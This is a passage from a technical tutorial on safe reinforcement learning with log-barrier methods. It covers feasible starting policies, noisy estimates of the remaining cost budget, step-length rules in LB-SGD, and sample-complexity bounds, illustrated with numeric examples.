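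The designer has to measure the cost of the network rather than the controller it copies, because the copy is imperfect and a policy gradient agent needs some randomness in its actions, which can add cost.

Too much caution also slows learning. Suppose the agent in the risky-action problem sets x through a single weight z, with x = 1/(1 + e^−z), as a softmax policy does. The gradient with respect to z is the slope of the objective times x(1 − x). With t = 20, it is about 0.007 at x = 0.01 and 0.045 at x = 0.1, so the more cautious agent starts learning six times more slowly. The best starting policy has positive slack but still takes the risky action occasionally.

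### Pretraining in a simulator or on logged data

Without such a controller, the designer can train one in a setting where violations do no harm, such as a simulator. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) used a modified IPO with eleven constraints to train walking policies for seven simulated legged robots. They varied friction, motor properties, sensor noise and delays during training so that the policies would tolerate similar variation on real robots. Training took about 32 hours on one consumer graphics card. They then ran the policies on two real robots with no further training.

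For one of the robots, Raibo, three constraints were checked against about 25 minutes of outdoor sensor data. Each sets a limit of 0.025 on how often the joints may leave their permitted range.

| Constraint | Cost in simulation | Cost on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint velocity | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | 0.001 | 0.002 |

All three costs stayed well below the limit, so the policy would have been a strictly feasible starting point for these constraints if training had continued. However, the torque cost doubled and would have exceeded a limit set just above its simulated value. The robot's sensors could not directly measure the other eight constraints, so the only evidence for those comes from simulation.

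Logged data can stand in for a simulator. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) fits several models of the environment to recorded episodes and judges each policy by the highest cost that any of them predicts. The paper uses this test throughout training, with LB-SGD as the optimizer, but a designer could also use it to screen a first policy before running it. On three navigation tasks with a budget of 25 per episode, the paper's algorithm was the only one of three to stay within budget throughout training. The paper also lists a safe first policy among the assumptions that are hard to validate in practice. Using the highest prediction helps only if at least one model predicts a cost as high as the true one. If the logs come from a single careful controller, all the models may be wrong in the same way about actions that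 the controller never took.

### Phase I: minimize the cost first

Classical interior-point methods do not assume a feasible start. They search for one, and Boyd and Vandenberghe call this search phase I. It adds a single number s to the problem:

minimize s, subject to J_Ci(π) − d_i ≤ s for every constraint i.

Any policy is feasible here if s is large enough, so the search can start anywhere. It can stop as soon as s falls below zero, because every slack is then positive. For a learning agent with one budget, this means minimizing the cost and ignoring the reward. In PPO, the designer replaces the reward advantage A with the negated cost advantage −A_C.

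With several budgets, a simple variant lowers one over-budget cost until it is within its limit, then moves on to the next. Kim and colleagues reject this approach for their eleven constraints because it becomes inefficient as the number of constraints grows.

Phase I discards whatever the policy had learned about earning reward. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* keeps some of it with a recovery step for a single constraint. The step combines two directions of equal length, with weight q on the direction that lowers cost fastest and 1 − q on the direction of the reward gradient. The printed formula also subtracts the reward direction, which would lower the reward, so an implementer should check the sign. To first order, the cost falls whenever q is above one half, even in the worst case, where the reward and cost gradients point the same way. With q = 0.75, the cost in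 that case falls half as fast as under pure cost minimization.

The serious drawback of phase I is that the policy exceeds the budget until the phase ends. In experiments by As and colleagues, the two competing algorithms, CPO and a Lagrangian method, started over the budget and needed roughly 1.5 million steps to get within it, or about 1,500 episodes of 1,000 steps each. On a real machine, these are exactly the violations that safe exploration is supposed to prevent, so phase I belongs in a simulator or on hardware that can tolerate them.

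### A loose budget that tightens

The designer can also keep the reward in the objective and relax the budget until the policy fits inside it. Kim and colleagues recompute each limit before every update:

temporary limit = max( d, J_C(current policy) + α d ).

A policy whose cost exceeds the real limit d always has a slack of αd below its temporary limit. With the Point-Gather numbers and α = 0.02, a policy with a cost of 0.8 bombs gets a temporary limit of 0.802. The temporary limit falls with the cost until the real limit replaces it.

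For every policy over the limit, this rule sets the slack at the start of an update to α d, so the effective penalty weight on the cost is 1/(t α d) regardless of the size of the violation. Like the fixed cap in OmniSafe, the rule works only if this weight is large enough to outweigh the incentive to increase reward. Otherwise, the cost rises and the temporary limit rises with it.

The tests of different settings are consistent with this interpretation. The cost in the table is the robot's average body velocity in uncommanded directions, and its limit is 0.35.

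| t | α | t × α | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.24 |

The two runs that ended over the limit have the same product t × α, so they have the same weight outside the limit, and they ended at almost the same cost. Once the policy is well inside the limit, t alone sets the weight, which is why the run with t = 10 ended with so much unused budget. That run also earned less reward. When α is very small, the temporary limit sits so close to the current policy that the optimizer, which rejects any update predicted to cross it, can take only small steps early in training.

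Kim and colleagues used t = 100 and α = 0.02 for every robot, and all the final policies met all their limits. This is good evidence that the method works in simulation, but not that it explores safely, which they considered unimportant in a simulator. Loosening the budget lets the policy exceed the real one during training, just as phase I does. Smoothed barriers, which a later section covers, can also start from a policy that exceeds the limit.

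### Re-entry at 80% of the budget

Whichever way the agent gets back inside the limit, it should not resume normal training exactly at the limit. *CSPO* derives the shortest step back to the limit, which goes straight down the cost gradient and has a length equal to the violation divided by the size of that gradient. In the risky-action problem, with the single weight z from above, an agent at x = 0.5 needs a step of 0.3/0.25 = 1.2. This takes it to x = 0.231, and a second step takes it to 0.2015. Each step falls short because the gradient flattens along the way, so the agent approaches 0.2 without ever getting below it. If it aims for 0.16 instead, two steps take it to 0.204 and then 0.164, which is safely below the limit.

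Milosevic and colleagues build such a target into C-TRPO, which puts a barrier in the trust region (a cap on how far one update may change the policy). When a policy is over the budget, C-TRPO drops the reward and the barrier and only minimizes cost. It returns to normal training once the cost is at or below 80% of the budget. With a budget of 25, recovery begins above 25 and ends at 20. This gap, called hysteresis, helps keep the algorithm from switching back and forth around a single threshold.

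Without the gap, a policy that starts outside the budget can get stuck at the limit. C-TRPO's formulas suggest that this happens because its barrier makes any change in cost count as a larger move, by an amount proportional to 1/slack. At a slack of 0.1 this term is 50 times as large as at a slack of 5, so an update can barely change the cost in either direction. A small error in the cost estimate is then enough to put the policy back in recovery. A plain log barrier would not get stuck this way, because its large weight pushes the policy inwards, but it is just as sensitive to errors in the slack.

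Milosevic and colleagues tested the rule on eight simulated tasks by adding it to CPO and removing it from C-TRPO. The rule made both algorithms safer but slightly lowered C-TRPO's reward. Even without the rule, C-TRPO had lower cost regret (total overshoot during training) than CPO with it. The rule adds little overhead to any barrier method, but most of C-TRPO's advantage over CPO came from the barrier.

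### When no feasible policy is known

When no starting policy can be found, a zero budget is the first thing to check. If costs are never negative, no policy has positive slack on a zero budget, so the log barrier is undefined for every policy, even one that incurs no cost. Kim and colleagues ran into this problem when constraining events that a robot should never cause, such as a fall. They found a limit of zero hard to satisfy when actions are random, so they used small positive limits, mostly 0.025.

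The designer can run phase I in a simulator from several random starts and use the lowest-cost policy as the starting policy if its cost is clearly below the budget d. With a neural network policy, a feasible policy may still exist even if every run settles above d, because the optimizer may be stuck or the network too limited. In a convex problem, converging above d would prove that no feasible point exists. For a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with few states and actions, solving a linear program over state-action frequencies gives the exact lowest achievable cost.

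It can also happen that each budget is achievable on its own but no policy meets them all. Boyd and Vandenberghe describe a version of phase I that minimizes the sum of the violations instead of the largest one. It tends to leave only a few constraints violated, which helps the designer locate the conflict. The designer can then raise one of those limits to the lowest cost found plus a margin, or change the agent's task.

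A designer can't tell whether the original limits are achievable just by loosening the budget, because a loosened budget always leaves some slack and training runs without an error even if the original limits can't be met. The designer has to compare the final costs with them.

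## Estimating the remaining budget near the limit

For a policy inside its budget, the barrier's effective penalty weight is w = 1/(t × slack), where the slack is the budget minus the policy's expected cost. An agent can only estimate the slack, by running a batch of episodes and subtracting their average cost from the budget. Liu and colleagues put this estimate into the logarithm as if it were exact, which does little harm while the slack is large. Near the limit, the slack becomes smaller than the error in its estimate, and w then depends more on which episodes happened to be in the batch than on the policy.

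### Dividing by a noisy number

The barrier gradient contains the cost gradient divided by the slack, which is the remaining budget. The agent estimates both from the same batch, so it divides one noisy estimate by another.

Suppose the budget is 25 and a policy's true expected cost is 24, so its slack is 1. Suppose also that the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 15 and that the agent runs 20 episodes per update. This batch size is realistic, since OmniSafe's documentation page *On-Policy Algorithms* gives a default of 20,000 steps per update, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. The standard error of the average cost is 15/√20 = 3.35, more than three times the slack. If the errors are roughly normal, the estimated slack is zero or negative in about 38% of updates, even though the policy is feasible.

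With t = 20 the correct weight is 0.05. The agent would use these instead:

| Estimated slack | Share of updates | Weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 50% | below 0.05 |
| 0.05 to 1 | 11% | 0.05 to 1 |
| 0 to 0.05 | 0.6% | above 1 |
| Zero or negative | 38% | undefined, or negative if the code never takes the logarithm |

The weight is too small in half of the updates. Among the updates with positive estimated slack, the median estimate is about 2.7, which gives a weight of 0.019. The agent therefore usually acts as if it had more budget left than it does. In the rare update where the estimated slack is just above zero, the weight is very large.

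The rare updates matter because their size has no upper limit. The probability that w exceeds a large value u is about 0.0057/u, so a weight above 1 occurs about once in 175 updates and a weight above 10 about once in 1,750. Under a normal distribution, an error ten times the usual size would almost never occur. A distribution that declines this slowly is called heavy-tailed, and averaging is a poor way to reduce its noise. One update with w = 10 pushes on the cost as hard as 200 updates with the correct weight.

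The estimated weight is also too high on average, even when the slack estimate is right on average. If the true slack is 5 and the estimate is equally likely to be 2 or 8, the reciprocals are 0.5 and 0.125, which average 0.31 instead of the correct 0.2. This happens because underestimating the slack raises the weight by more than an equal overestimate lowers it.

### The deviation bound in LB-SGD

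Usmanova and colleagues bound this error for LB-SGD. They assume that the estimates of cost and gradient are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. The ratio of two such estimates does not inherit this property. For a single constraint, and in the notation used here, their Lemma 1 puts the error in the barrier gradient, with probability at least 1 − δ, at no more than

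b_0 + q v_0 + (1/(t ŝ)) × (b_1 + q v_1) + q L σ / (t s ŝ), where q = √ln(1/δ).

Here s is the true slack and ŝ is its estimate. The reward gradient has bias b_0 and noise v_0, and the cost gradient has bias b_1 and noise v_1. The noise in the average cost is σ. L is the most that the expected cost can change per unit change in the network's weights. Averaging over n episodes divides v_0, v_1 and σ by √n but leaves b_0 and b_1 unchanged.

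The term b_0 + q v_0 does not depend on the slack, because the reward gradient is never divided by it. The next part is the error in the cost gradient multiplied by the penalty weight. This weight is inversely proportional to the estimated slack, so the same gradient error contributes twenty times as much at an estimated slack of 0.05 as at 1. The last part comes from the error in the estimated slack itself. Since 1/ŝ − 1/s = (s − ŝ)/(s ŝ), an error of size σ in the slack produces an error of about σ/(s ŝ) in its reciprocal, which is large near the limit because both s and ŝ are small there.

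A second bound covers the average error, or bias:

L σ / (t s²) + b_0 + b_1/(t s).

The bound's leading term remains even if both gradient estimates are unbiased. It grows with 1/s², so halving the slack quadruples it. The penalty is at most L/(t s), and dividing the leading term by this gives σ/s. In the example σ/s is 3.35, so the bound allows a bias more than three times as large as the penalty and is too loose to be useful.

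The bound is loose when the noise is small. With σ = 0.1 at a slack of 1, it allows a bias of 10% of the penalty, but a series expansion gives a bias of about 1% if the errors in the slack and the cost gradient are unrelated. The expansion is reasonable here because zero slack is ten standard errors away. If the errors are exactly normal, the mean of 1/ŝ does not exist, however small σ is, because estimates can always fall arbitrarily close to zero. The bias bound is therefore meaningful only where such estimates are too unlikely to matter. Usmanova and colleagues warn that the ratio can behave very badly when the mean of the denominator is below its variance, as in the example, where the mean is 1 and the variance is 11.25.

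### Errors that more episodes do not remove

Practical algorithms estimate the cost gradient using a critic, a second network that predicts future cost from each state. The critic's errors enter the bound as b_1, and a larger batch does not average them out if they are systematic, for instance because the agent rarely visits the states where cost arises. *CSPO* lists sparse and discontinuous costs as sources of noise in cost-gradient estimates, and criticizes large penalty coefficients because they can amplify gradient errors. A barrier also produces large coefficients near the limit, where these errors are most dangerous.

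Cutting episodes short biases the slack estimate. Ni and Kamgarpour, who apply LB-SGD to CMDPs, show that stopping after H steps can omit up to γ^H/(1 − γ) of the discounted cost if each step costs at most 1. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.004 for 1,000 steps, which hardly matters, and 0.66 for 500 steps, which is most of a slack of 1.

The slack estimate also goes out of date during an update. If the true slack shrinks from 1 to 0.2 over PPO's passes through one batch, the correct weight rises from 0.05 to 0.25, but code that computes w once per batch keeps using 0.05. OmniSafe's (2023) base class for policy gradient algorithms can end the passes early when the new action probabilities have moved too far from the old ones. That check ignores cost, so a small change in behaviour can still use up a small slack.

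Raising t makes these problems worse at the point where the agent settles. In the direction of the cost gradient, the barrier's curvature is about ‖∇J_C‖²/(t s²). Near the barrier's solution, the slack s is about 1/(t λ*), where λ* is the ideal Lagrange multiplier, so the curvature is about t λ*² ‖∇J_C‖², which is proportional to t. In the risky-action problem, the agent settles at a slack of 0.05 when t = 20, and an error of 0.005 in the slack changes the weight on the cost gradient from 1 to 0.91 or 1.11. When t = 100, it settles at a slack of 0.01, and the same error changes the weight to 0.67 or 2.

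### Larger batches

Running more episodes is the only remedy that directly reduces the noise. The table continues the example with episodes of 1,000 steps and a training run of 10 million steps, the length given by OmniSafe's default settings.

| Episodes per update | Standard error | Updates with estimated slack at or below zero | Updates in the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.35 | 38% | 500 |
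| 100 | 1.5 | 25% | 100 |
| 225 | 1 | 16% | 44 |
| 900 | 0.5 | 2% | 11 |

Cutting the standard error to 0.5 takes (15/0.5)² = 900 episodes per update, which reduces the number of updates from 500 to 11. Few policies could learn a task in 11 updates, so in practice the designer would need a much longer run.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that the number of episodes needed to estimate the barrier gradient to a given accuracy grows as 1/(t² × slack⁴). The fourth power follows from the bias bound, where the error is proportional to σ/slack² and σ falls only as the inverse square root of the number of episodes. Reducing the slack from 5 to 1 therefore requires 625 times as many episodes for the same accuracy. At a fixed slack, a larger t reduces the number of episodes needed, but it also lets the agent settle closer to the limit. At the barrier's solution, the slack shrinks as 1/t, so the requirement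 grows as t².

A designer can therefore keep batches small while the slack is large and enlarge them as it shrinks. In Ni and Kamgarpour's grid-world experiment, LB-SGD explored safely but, as they expected, needed more samples per update near the boundary. They leave open whether this is a weakness of the algorithm and its analysis or whether any safe exploration method would need the extra samples.

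Reusing old episodes requires less new data. OmniSafe's documentation describes the logged cost as the average over the current round of training, but the code averages over the last 50 episodes, and IPO's weight depends on that average. If the policy has not changed over those episodes, the standard error in the example drops to 2.12 and the share of updates with no apparent slack drops to 32%.

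The average then lags behind the policy. With 20 episodes per update, the window holds 20 episodes from the current policy, 20 from the previous one and 10 from the one before that. If the cost has been rising by 2 per update and has now reached 24, the average is 22.4, and the agent measures a slack of 2.6 when it has 1. It therefore gives the cost a weight of 0.019 instead of 0.05, which penalizes cost too little as the policy approaches the limit.

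### A lower confidence bound on the slack

An agent that cannot afford an accurate estimate can use a pessimistic one. LB-SGD subtracts a margin from the estimated slack:

lower bound = ŝ − σ √ln(1/δ).

The true slack is at least this large with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the margin in the example is 3.35 × 1.73 = 5.8. LB-SGD uses the lower bound to limit the length of each step, using a rule derived in the next section. It still computes the weight in its gradient from the plain average, so the confidence bound does not reduce the noise in the gradient's direction.

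A designer can also use the lower bound in the weight, which keeps the agent well below the limit. A policy with a cost of 24 would typically have a lower bound of −4.8, and only policies with a cost below about 19 would typically have a positive one. The agent therefore leaves almost a quarter of its budget unused to allow for measurement error.

A guarantee for the whole run requires a larger margin. Usmanova and colleagues divide the permitted failure probability by the number of updates and constraints. For a 5% chance of any failure in 500 updates, δ is 0.0001 and the margin rises to 10.2, about 40% of the budget. With 900 episodes per update and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.87. Unlike a fixed safety margin, this one shrinks as the agent's estimates improve, so the agent recovers unused budget. A designer who lowers the budget instead has to guess the noise beforehand.

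The method needs a value for σ, which LB-SGD takes as an input. Estimating σ from the same batch as the cost is unreliable when costs are rare. Suppose an agent on Point-Gather, with a limit of 0.1 bombs per episode, picks up one bomb in 9% of its episodes and none in the rest. About 15% of batches of 20 episodes then contain no bombs. In those batches, the estimated cost and noise are both zero, so the lower bound on the slack is 0.1, while the true slack is 0.01.

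Ni and Kamgarpour avoid this by assuming only that the cost or benefit of each step lies between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an episode's discounted total can then be anywhere between −100 and 100, and their bound has to allow for the extremes. It requires about 74,000 episodes to estimate the average to within 1 with 95% confidence, whereas a designer who knows that the standard deviation is 15 needs about 860. The bound holds for any cost signal within the assumed per-step range, but it requires far too many episodes for most training runs.

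### Capping the weight

Public code mostly does not reduce the noise, but limits its effect. OmniSafe's version of IPO adds 10⁻⁸ to the estimated slack before dividing, which prevents division by zero only when the average cost equals the limit exactly. Beyond that, it relies on W, its cap on the weight. It does not compute a confidence bound or change the batch size near the limit.

The weight is κ/ŝ when the estimated slack ŝ is above κ/W, where κ plays the role of 1/t. Below that threshold, including when ŝ is negative, the weight is W. A constant weight is the gradient of a straight line, so capping the weight amounts to extending the logarithm linearly, as smoothed barriers do explicitly.

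With t = 20 and a cap of W = 1, the policy in the example receives the maximum weight in 39% of updates. Its average weight is about 0.42, eight times the correct 0.05, and nearly all of that comes from the capped updates. Near the limit, W therefore controls the agent's caution, and t hardly matters. The weight also varies widely between updates, since an estimated slack of 3 gives a weight of 0.017 and an estimated slack of −0.1 gives 1.

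Under such a cap, a policy that earns a lot of reward per unit of cost settles outside the budget. If λ* is 0.8, the average weight has to be about 0.8 to hold the policy steady, so the cap must apply in roughly four out of five updates. With a standard error of 3.35, this requires a true cost of about 27.8, which is 2.8 above the limit.

IPO's results in *CSPO*, whose experiments use the OmniSafe library, are consistent with this. The cost limit was 25 on all nine tasks, and IPO's final cost was between 25.6 and 28.6 on six of them. *CSPO* does not investigate the cause, and a poor choice of κ or W for these tasks could also explain the results.

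OmniSafe logs the weight after every update, so a designer can easily check for this problem. If the weight equals W in a third or more of the updates, the barrier is acting mostly as a fixed penalty.

*CSPO*, which is not a barrier method, also divides by a noisy quantity, the squared length of the cost gradient. It clips the resulting weight and smooths it with a moving average over successive updates. The same smoothing would remove most spikes from a barrier's weight, but it would also delay the response to a shrinking slack, and this kind of delay makes Lagrangian methods oscillate.

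### Rescaling and clipping the gradient

OmniSafe divides the update by 1 + w, which keeps it at an ordinary size even when the weight w is 100. This protects the optimizer as well as the policy. Adam divides its steps by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so one huge gradient would shrink later steps.

The rescaling is safe only because the cap is applied first. Otherwise, with t = 20, an estimated slack of −0.05 would give w = −1, and the rescaling would divide by zero. Slightly larger violations would give weights between −1 and 0, and the rescaling would magnify an update that already rewards the agent for incurring cost.

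Rescaling slows reward learning whenever w is large. It also weakens the cap, because it shrinks the updates with the most weight on cost the most. In the example with W = 1, the average weight is 0.42, but the balance between cost and reward over many updates corresponds to a weight of about 0.28. With rescaling, a policy outside its limit would settle even further outside it.

OmniSafe's base class has an option for gradient clipping. If the policy network's gradient exceeds a set maximum length, the code shortens it to that maximum without changing its direction. After clipping, a barrier gradient with a mistaken weight of 10 still points almost entirely towards lower cost, so the agent loses little more than one update's worth of reward progress. If the code lets the weight go negative, the clipped gradient still points in the wrong direction.

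The cap, the rescaling and the clip act only on weights that are too large, which err on the side of caution. They don't correct the half of all updates in which the agent overestimates its slack and the weight is too small. Those updates are of ordinary size, so they pass every check, and they move the policy towards the limit. Larger batches make these errors smaller, and a lower confidence bound on the slack makes them rarer, but larger batches need more samples and the bound keeps the policy further from the limit. OmniSafe's IPO uses neither.

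### C-TRPO with noisy cost estimates

Milosevic and colleagues tested how their trust-region barrier method, C-TRPO, responds to noisy cost estimates. They trained it on AntVelocity, where a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for distance and incurs cost for moving too fast, and added random noise of several strengths to the estimates of the cost value function. The final reward fell slightly when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. Cost regret rose with the amount of noise.

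The noise mainly affected safety, so an evaluation of final reward alone would have missed most of its effect. The test was mild, though, because C-TRPO finished the main benchmark on this task at a cost of about 19 with a limit of 25, and small errors could do little with a slack of around 6. The added noise was also random from one estimate to the next, which lets much of it cancel over a batch, while the errors of a critic that consistently underestimates cost do not cancel. A harder test would hold a policy at a slack of 1 and make the critic consistently underestimate cost.

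Milosevic and colleagues also report that C-TRPO's performance depends closely on how precisely it estimates the cost advantage and value functions. Raising the barrier strength β above 1 lowered the reward, which they attribute partly to the barrier term being noisier than the rest of the trust region. They suggest that the estimates are more reliable for strictly safe policies, which is one reason C-TRPO's recovery rule aims for 80% of the budget. In most of their tasks, violations became smaller as training converged, which they take as a sign that the estimates improve once the policy changes more slowly.

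## Limiting each update so the next policy stays inside

A policy update can exceed the cost limit even though the barrier penalty is infinite there. The agent computes the barrier's gradient at its current policy, where the penalty is finite, and then takes a step of finite length. The update does not check the penalty along the way, so a step that is too long can cross the limit.

This happens easily in the risky-action problem. With a budget of 0.2 and t = 100, a policy at x = 0.1 has a slack of 0.1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, so the slope of the barrier objective is 0.9. A gradient step with a step size of 0.15 moves x by 0.135, to 0.235, which is over budget. The penalty is infinite at x = 0.2, but the update used only the slope at x = 0.1.

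A step can also be too long in the safe direction. Close to the limit, the weight on the cost gradient is very large, so a fixed step size moves the policy far back inside. With one limit, this only lowers reward. But if a delivery robot has limits on both collisions and delays, a large step away from the collision limit can push it over the delay limit.

Unlike a textbook solver, a learning agent cannot test a step before taking it, so it has to choose a safe step length beforehand. In IPO, the length depends on the optimizer and PPO's clip, neither of which accounts for the slack. LB-SGD, from Usmanova and colleagues, computes the length from the slack.

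### Spending at most half the slack

LB-SGD limits each step so that no constraint loses more than half its slack, so the slack can shrink but never reach zero. Even after ten updates that each use up half the remaining slack, about a thousandth of the original is left.

To turn this into a length, the agent needs to know how much the cost can rise along the step. It can measure the slope of the cost at its current policy, but the slope may change on the way. The smoothness constant M limits this change: the gradient of the expected cost changes by at most M for each unit of distance in the network's weights. For a step of length h, this gives

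new cost ≤ old cost + slope × h + (M/2) h²,

where the slope is the rate at which the cost rises in the direction of the step. The step uses at most half of the slack s if

slope × h + (M/2) h² ≤ s/2.

The longest step that satisfies this is the positive root of a quadratic equation:

h = ( √(slope² + sM) − slope ) / M = s / ( slope + √(slope² + sM) ).

The second form comes from multiplying top and bottom by √(slope² + sM) + slope. Since √(slope² + sM) is at most |slope| + √(sM), a somewhat shorter step is also safe, and this is the rule that LB-SGD uses:

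h = s / ( 2|slope| + √(sM) ).

With several constraints, the agent computes h for each one and uses the smallest value. The table compares the rule with the exact root for M = 4 and a cost that changes at a rate of 2 along the step.

| Slack | LB-SGD's rule | Exact root, step towards the limit | Exact root, step away from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.207 | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.0216 | 0.0244 | 1.02 |
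| 0.01 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | 1.00 |

The rule shortens steps towards the limit only slightly. It is far too strict on steps away from the limit, because it uses the absolute value of the slope and so treats both directions alike. At a slack of 0.01, the exact root allows a step away about 400 times as long as the rule does. A policy that has come close to the limit therefore moves away from it slowly.

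An earlier version of the method limited the step length to s/(2L), where s is the slack and L is the steepest slope the cost can have anywhere. The newer rule helps most when a step runs parallel to the limit, so that the cost's slope along the step is zero. In that case, with a slack of 0.01, M = 4 and L = 2, the newer rule allows a length of 0.05, while the older one allows 0.0025.

A second cap in LB-SGD keeps the agent from overshooting the barrier's optimum by limiting the step size to 1 divided by a bound on the barrier's curvature. Near a limit, the largest term in that bound is 8 × slope²/(t s²). In the risky-action problem, where the cost is linear in x, this cap gives a step size of t s²/8, so each update near the resting point closes one eighth of the remaining distance for any t.

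With noisy data, the agent applies the rule using a lower confidence bound on the slack and an upper confidence bound on the slope. In the earlier example, with a margin of 10.2 on a budget of 25, the lower bound on the slack is typically zero by the time the cost reaches 14.8, so the safe step has length zero. Usmanova and colleagues note that the algorithm stops there without converging. The remedy is to run more episodes per update.

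The constant M matters just as much. Ni and Kamgarpour derive M = (M_g² + M_h)/(1 − γ)² for rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, where M_g and M_h bound the first and second derivatives of log π. For a tabular softmax policy they set both bounds to 1, so M is about 22 at γ = 0.7 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99. With M = 20,000, the step at a slack of 1 in the table shrinks from 0.167 to 0.007. Overestimating M slows learning, and underestimating it removes the guarantee.

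C3PO, which a later section covers, brings a similar cap on budget use to PPO.

### The safety theorem and its assumptions

To keep the probability of any constraint violation during the run at or below p, LB-SGD computes each confidence bound at the level δ = p/(mT), where m is the number of constraints and T is the number of updates. The proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − p, every policy it runs satisfies every constraint. (The printed theorem has 1 − δ, a stronger guarantee that the proof does not support.) The first policy is feasible, and for each constraint, each update leaves at least half of the slack with probability 1 − δ, so the mT failure probabilities add up to at most p.

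Usmanova and colleagues make five assumptions:

1. **Smoothness.** The reward and the costs change at a limited rate as the weights change, and so do their gradients. The designer knows upper bounds on these rates, including L and M.
2. **Noise.** Cost estimates are unbiased and sub-Gaussian. Gradient estimates may have a bias. The designer knows bounds on the noise and on the bias.
3. **Safe start.** The designer knows a policy with slack of at least β on every constraint.
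4. **A way out.** Near the limits, some single direction in the space of weights lowers all the costs that are close to their limits, each at a rate of at least r.
5. **Bounded region.** The distance between any two feasible settings of the weights is at most R.

The safety proof uses only the first three. The fifth enters the convergence rates for convex problems. The fourth keeps the agent from stalling with almost no slack: with enough episodes per update, it guarantees a slack of at least c/t throughout the run, where

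c = ½ × ( r / (4L(2m + 1)) )^m.

The exponent m makes this guarantee weak when there are several constraints. If r is half of L, c is 0.02 for one constraint, 0.0003 for two and about 10⁻¹⁰ for five. The agent would need far too many episodes to measure a slack that small. The problem can be worse without the fourth assumption. Ni and Kamgarpour construct an example in which the slack falls to the order of e^(−t), about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for t = 20.

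### Where the samples go

For a general problem, LB-SGD finds an approximately stationary policy. At such a policy, the reward gradient and the weighted cost gradients nearly cancel, and each weight times its slack is at most ε. Reaching accuracy ε requires setting t = 1/ε and drawing on the order of ε⁻⁷ samples.

Until the agent stops, the length of the barrier gradient and the step size are both at least of order 1/t. Each update improves the objective by about the step size times the squared gradient length, which is at least of order 1/t³. Because the total possible improvement is limited, the agent needs at most order t³ updates.

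The second is the number of samples per update. For a fixed accuracy, this number grows as 1/(t² s⁴), as the previous section explained. The error in the barrier gradient must also stay below 1/t, the threshold at which the agent stops, which multiplies the number of samples by t². Since the slack s is of order 1/t, each update needs order t⁴ samples.

With a sample bound of order ε⁻⁷, halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 128. Even without a safety requirement, every method that uses noisy gradients needs at least order ε⁻⁴ samples in the worst case, which is a factor of 16 for each halving. Usmanova and colleagues attribute the extra factor of ε⁻³ to safety. This factor is better read as an upper estimate of what safety adds, because ε⁻⁷ comes from their proof for one algorithm, and a better algorithm or a tighter proof might lower it.

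The rates improve to ε⁻⁶ for convex problems and ε⁻⁵ for strongly convex ones, where LB-SGD raises t in stages. If the agent can measure only rewards and costs, it has to estimate gradients from differences between nearby policies, and all these rates are multiplied by d², where d is the number of weights. For a network with 588,400 weights, d² is about 3.5 × 10¹¹, so large policies need policy gradients.

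A stationary policy can also be bad, as in the two-decision problem, where the overcautious agent stays at x = 0.

### The guarantee for the final policy

Ni and Kamgarpour use the structure of CMDPs to prove a stronger result. With order ε⁻⁶ samples, ignoring logarithms, the final policy comes within order ε of the best possible reward, plus an error that depends on the network. With high probability, all policies during training stay within the cost limits. The proof needs assumptions like those above and two conditions on the policy class.

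One condition is relaxed Fisher non-degeneracy. The Fisher information matrix is the average, over the states and actions the policy visits, of the gradient of log π(a|s) times its own transpose. Its eigenvalues measure how strongly the action probabilities respond to changing the weights in different directions, and a zero eigenvalue means that a change in that direction has no effect on them. The usual condition requires every eigenvalue to be at least some μ_F > 0. A tabular softmax policy always fails this, because adding the same number to all the scores in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. The relaxed condition requires only the nonzero eigenvalues to be at least μ_F.

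In the risky-action problem with a single softmax weight, the matrix is the single number x(1 − x), which is 0.16 at the optimum x = 0.2 and about 0.01 at x = 0.01. The number of samples in the bound is proportional to 1/μ_F, so the bound requires many more samples if the policy class includes very cautious, nearly deterministic policies.

The other condition limits the transfer error, written ε_bias in the earlier bound. Suppose a linear model, fitted to data from the current policy, predicts each action's advantage from the gradient of log π. The transfer error is this model's mean squared error on the states and actions that the optimal policy would visit. More samples do not reduce it, and the final bound includes its square root multiplied by a factor that grows quickly with the number of constraints.

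Under these two conditions, a policy with a small barrier gradient must be nearly optimal. Each update therefore closes a fraction of order μ_F/t² of the remaining gap in reward, so the agent needs about t² updates instead of t³. Each update still takes about t⁴ samples, for a total of order ε⁻⁶ samples.

Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with other policy gradient methods for CMDPs, some of which need a simulator that the designer can restart from any state and action.

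| Algorithm | Samples, order | Which policies the guarantee covers | Needs a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD-ANPG | ε⁻³ | the average violation over training is at most order ε | yes |
| C-NPG-PDA | ε⁻⁴ | the average over training is within the limit | no |
| LB-SGD | ε⁻⁶ | every policy, with high probability | no |
| RPG-PD | ε⁻¹⁴ | the final policy | yes |

LB-SGD needs ε⁻² times as many samples as C-NPG-PDA, which also works without a simulator. Ignoring constants, that is 100 times as many at ε = 0.1. In return, LB-SGD gives a substantially stronger guarantee, which covers each policy rather than only the average. An agent whose policies alternate between costs of 15 and 35 meets a budget of 25 on average, although every second policy exceeds it. The ε⁻² factor compares two upper bounds, so the actual gap may differ. Such bounds depend heavily on the proof, as RPG-PD's ε⁻¹⁴ for a weaker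 guarantee shows.

### LB-SGD against a hand-tuned IPO

Ni and Kamgarpour compared LB-SGD with RPG-PD and with IPO at three fixed step sizes on a 36-cell grid, over ten random seeds. The agent tries to reach a rewarded cell while limiting the time it spends in two penalized areas, each with its own constraint, and one move in ten goes in a random direction. The policy is a softmax table, γ is 0.7 and t is 100.

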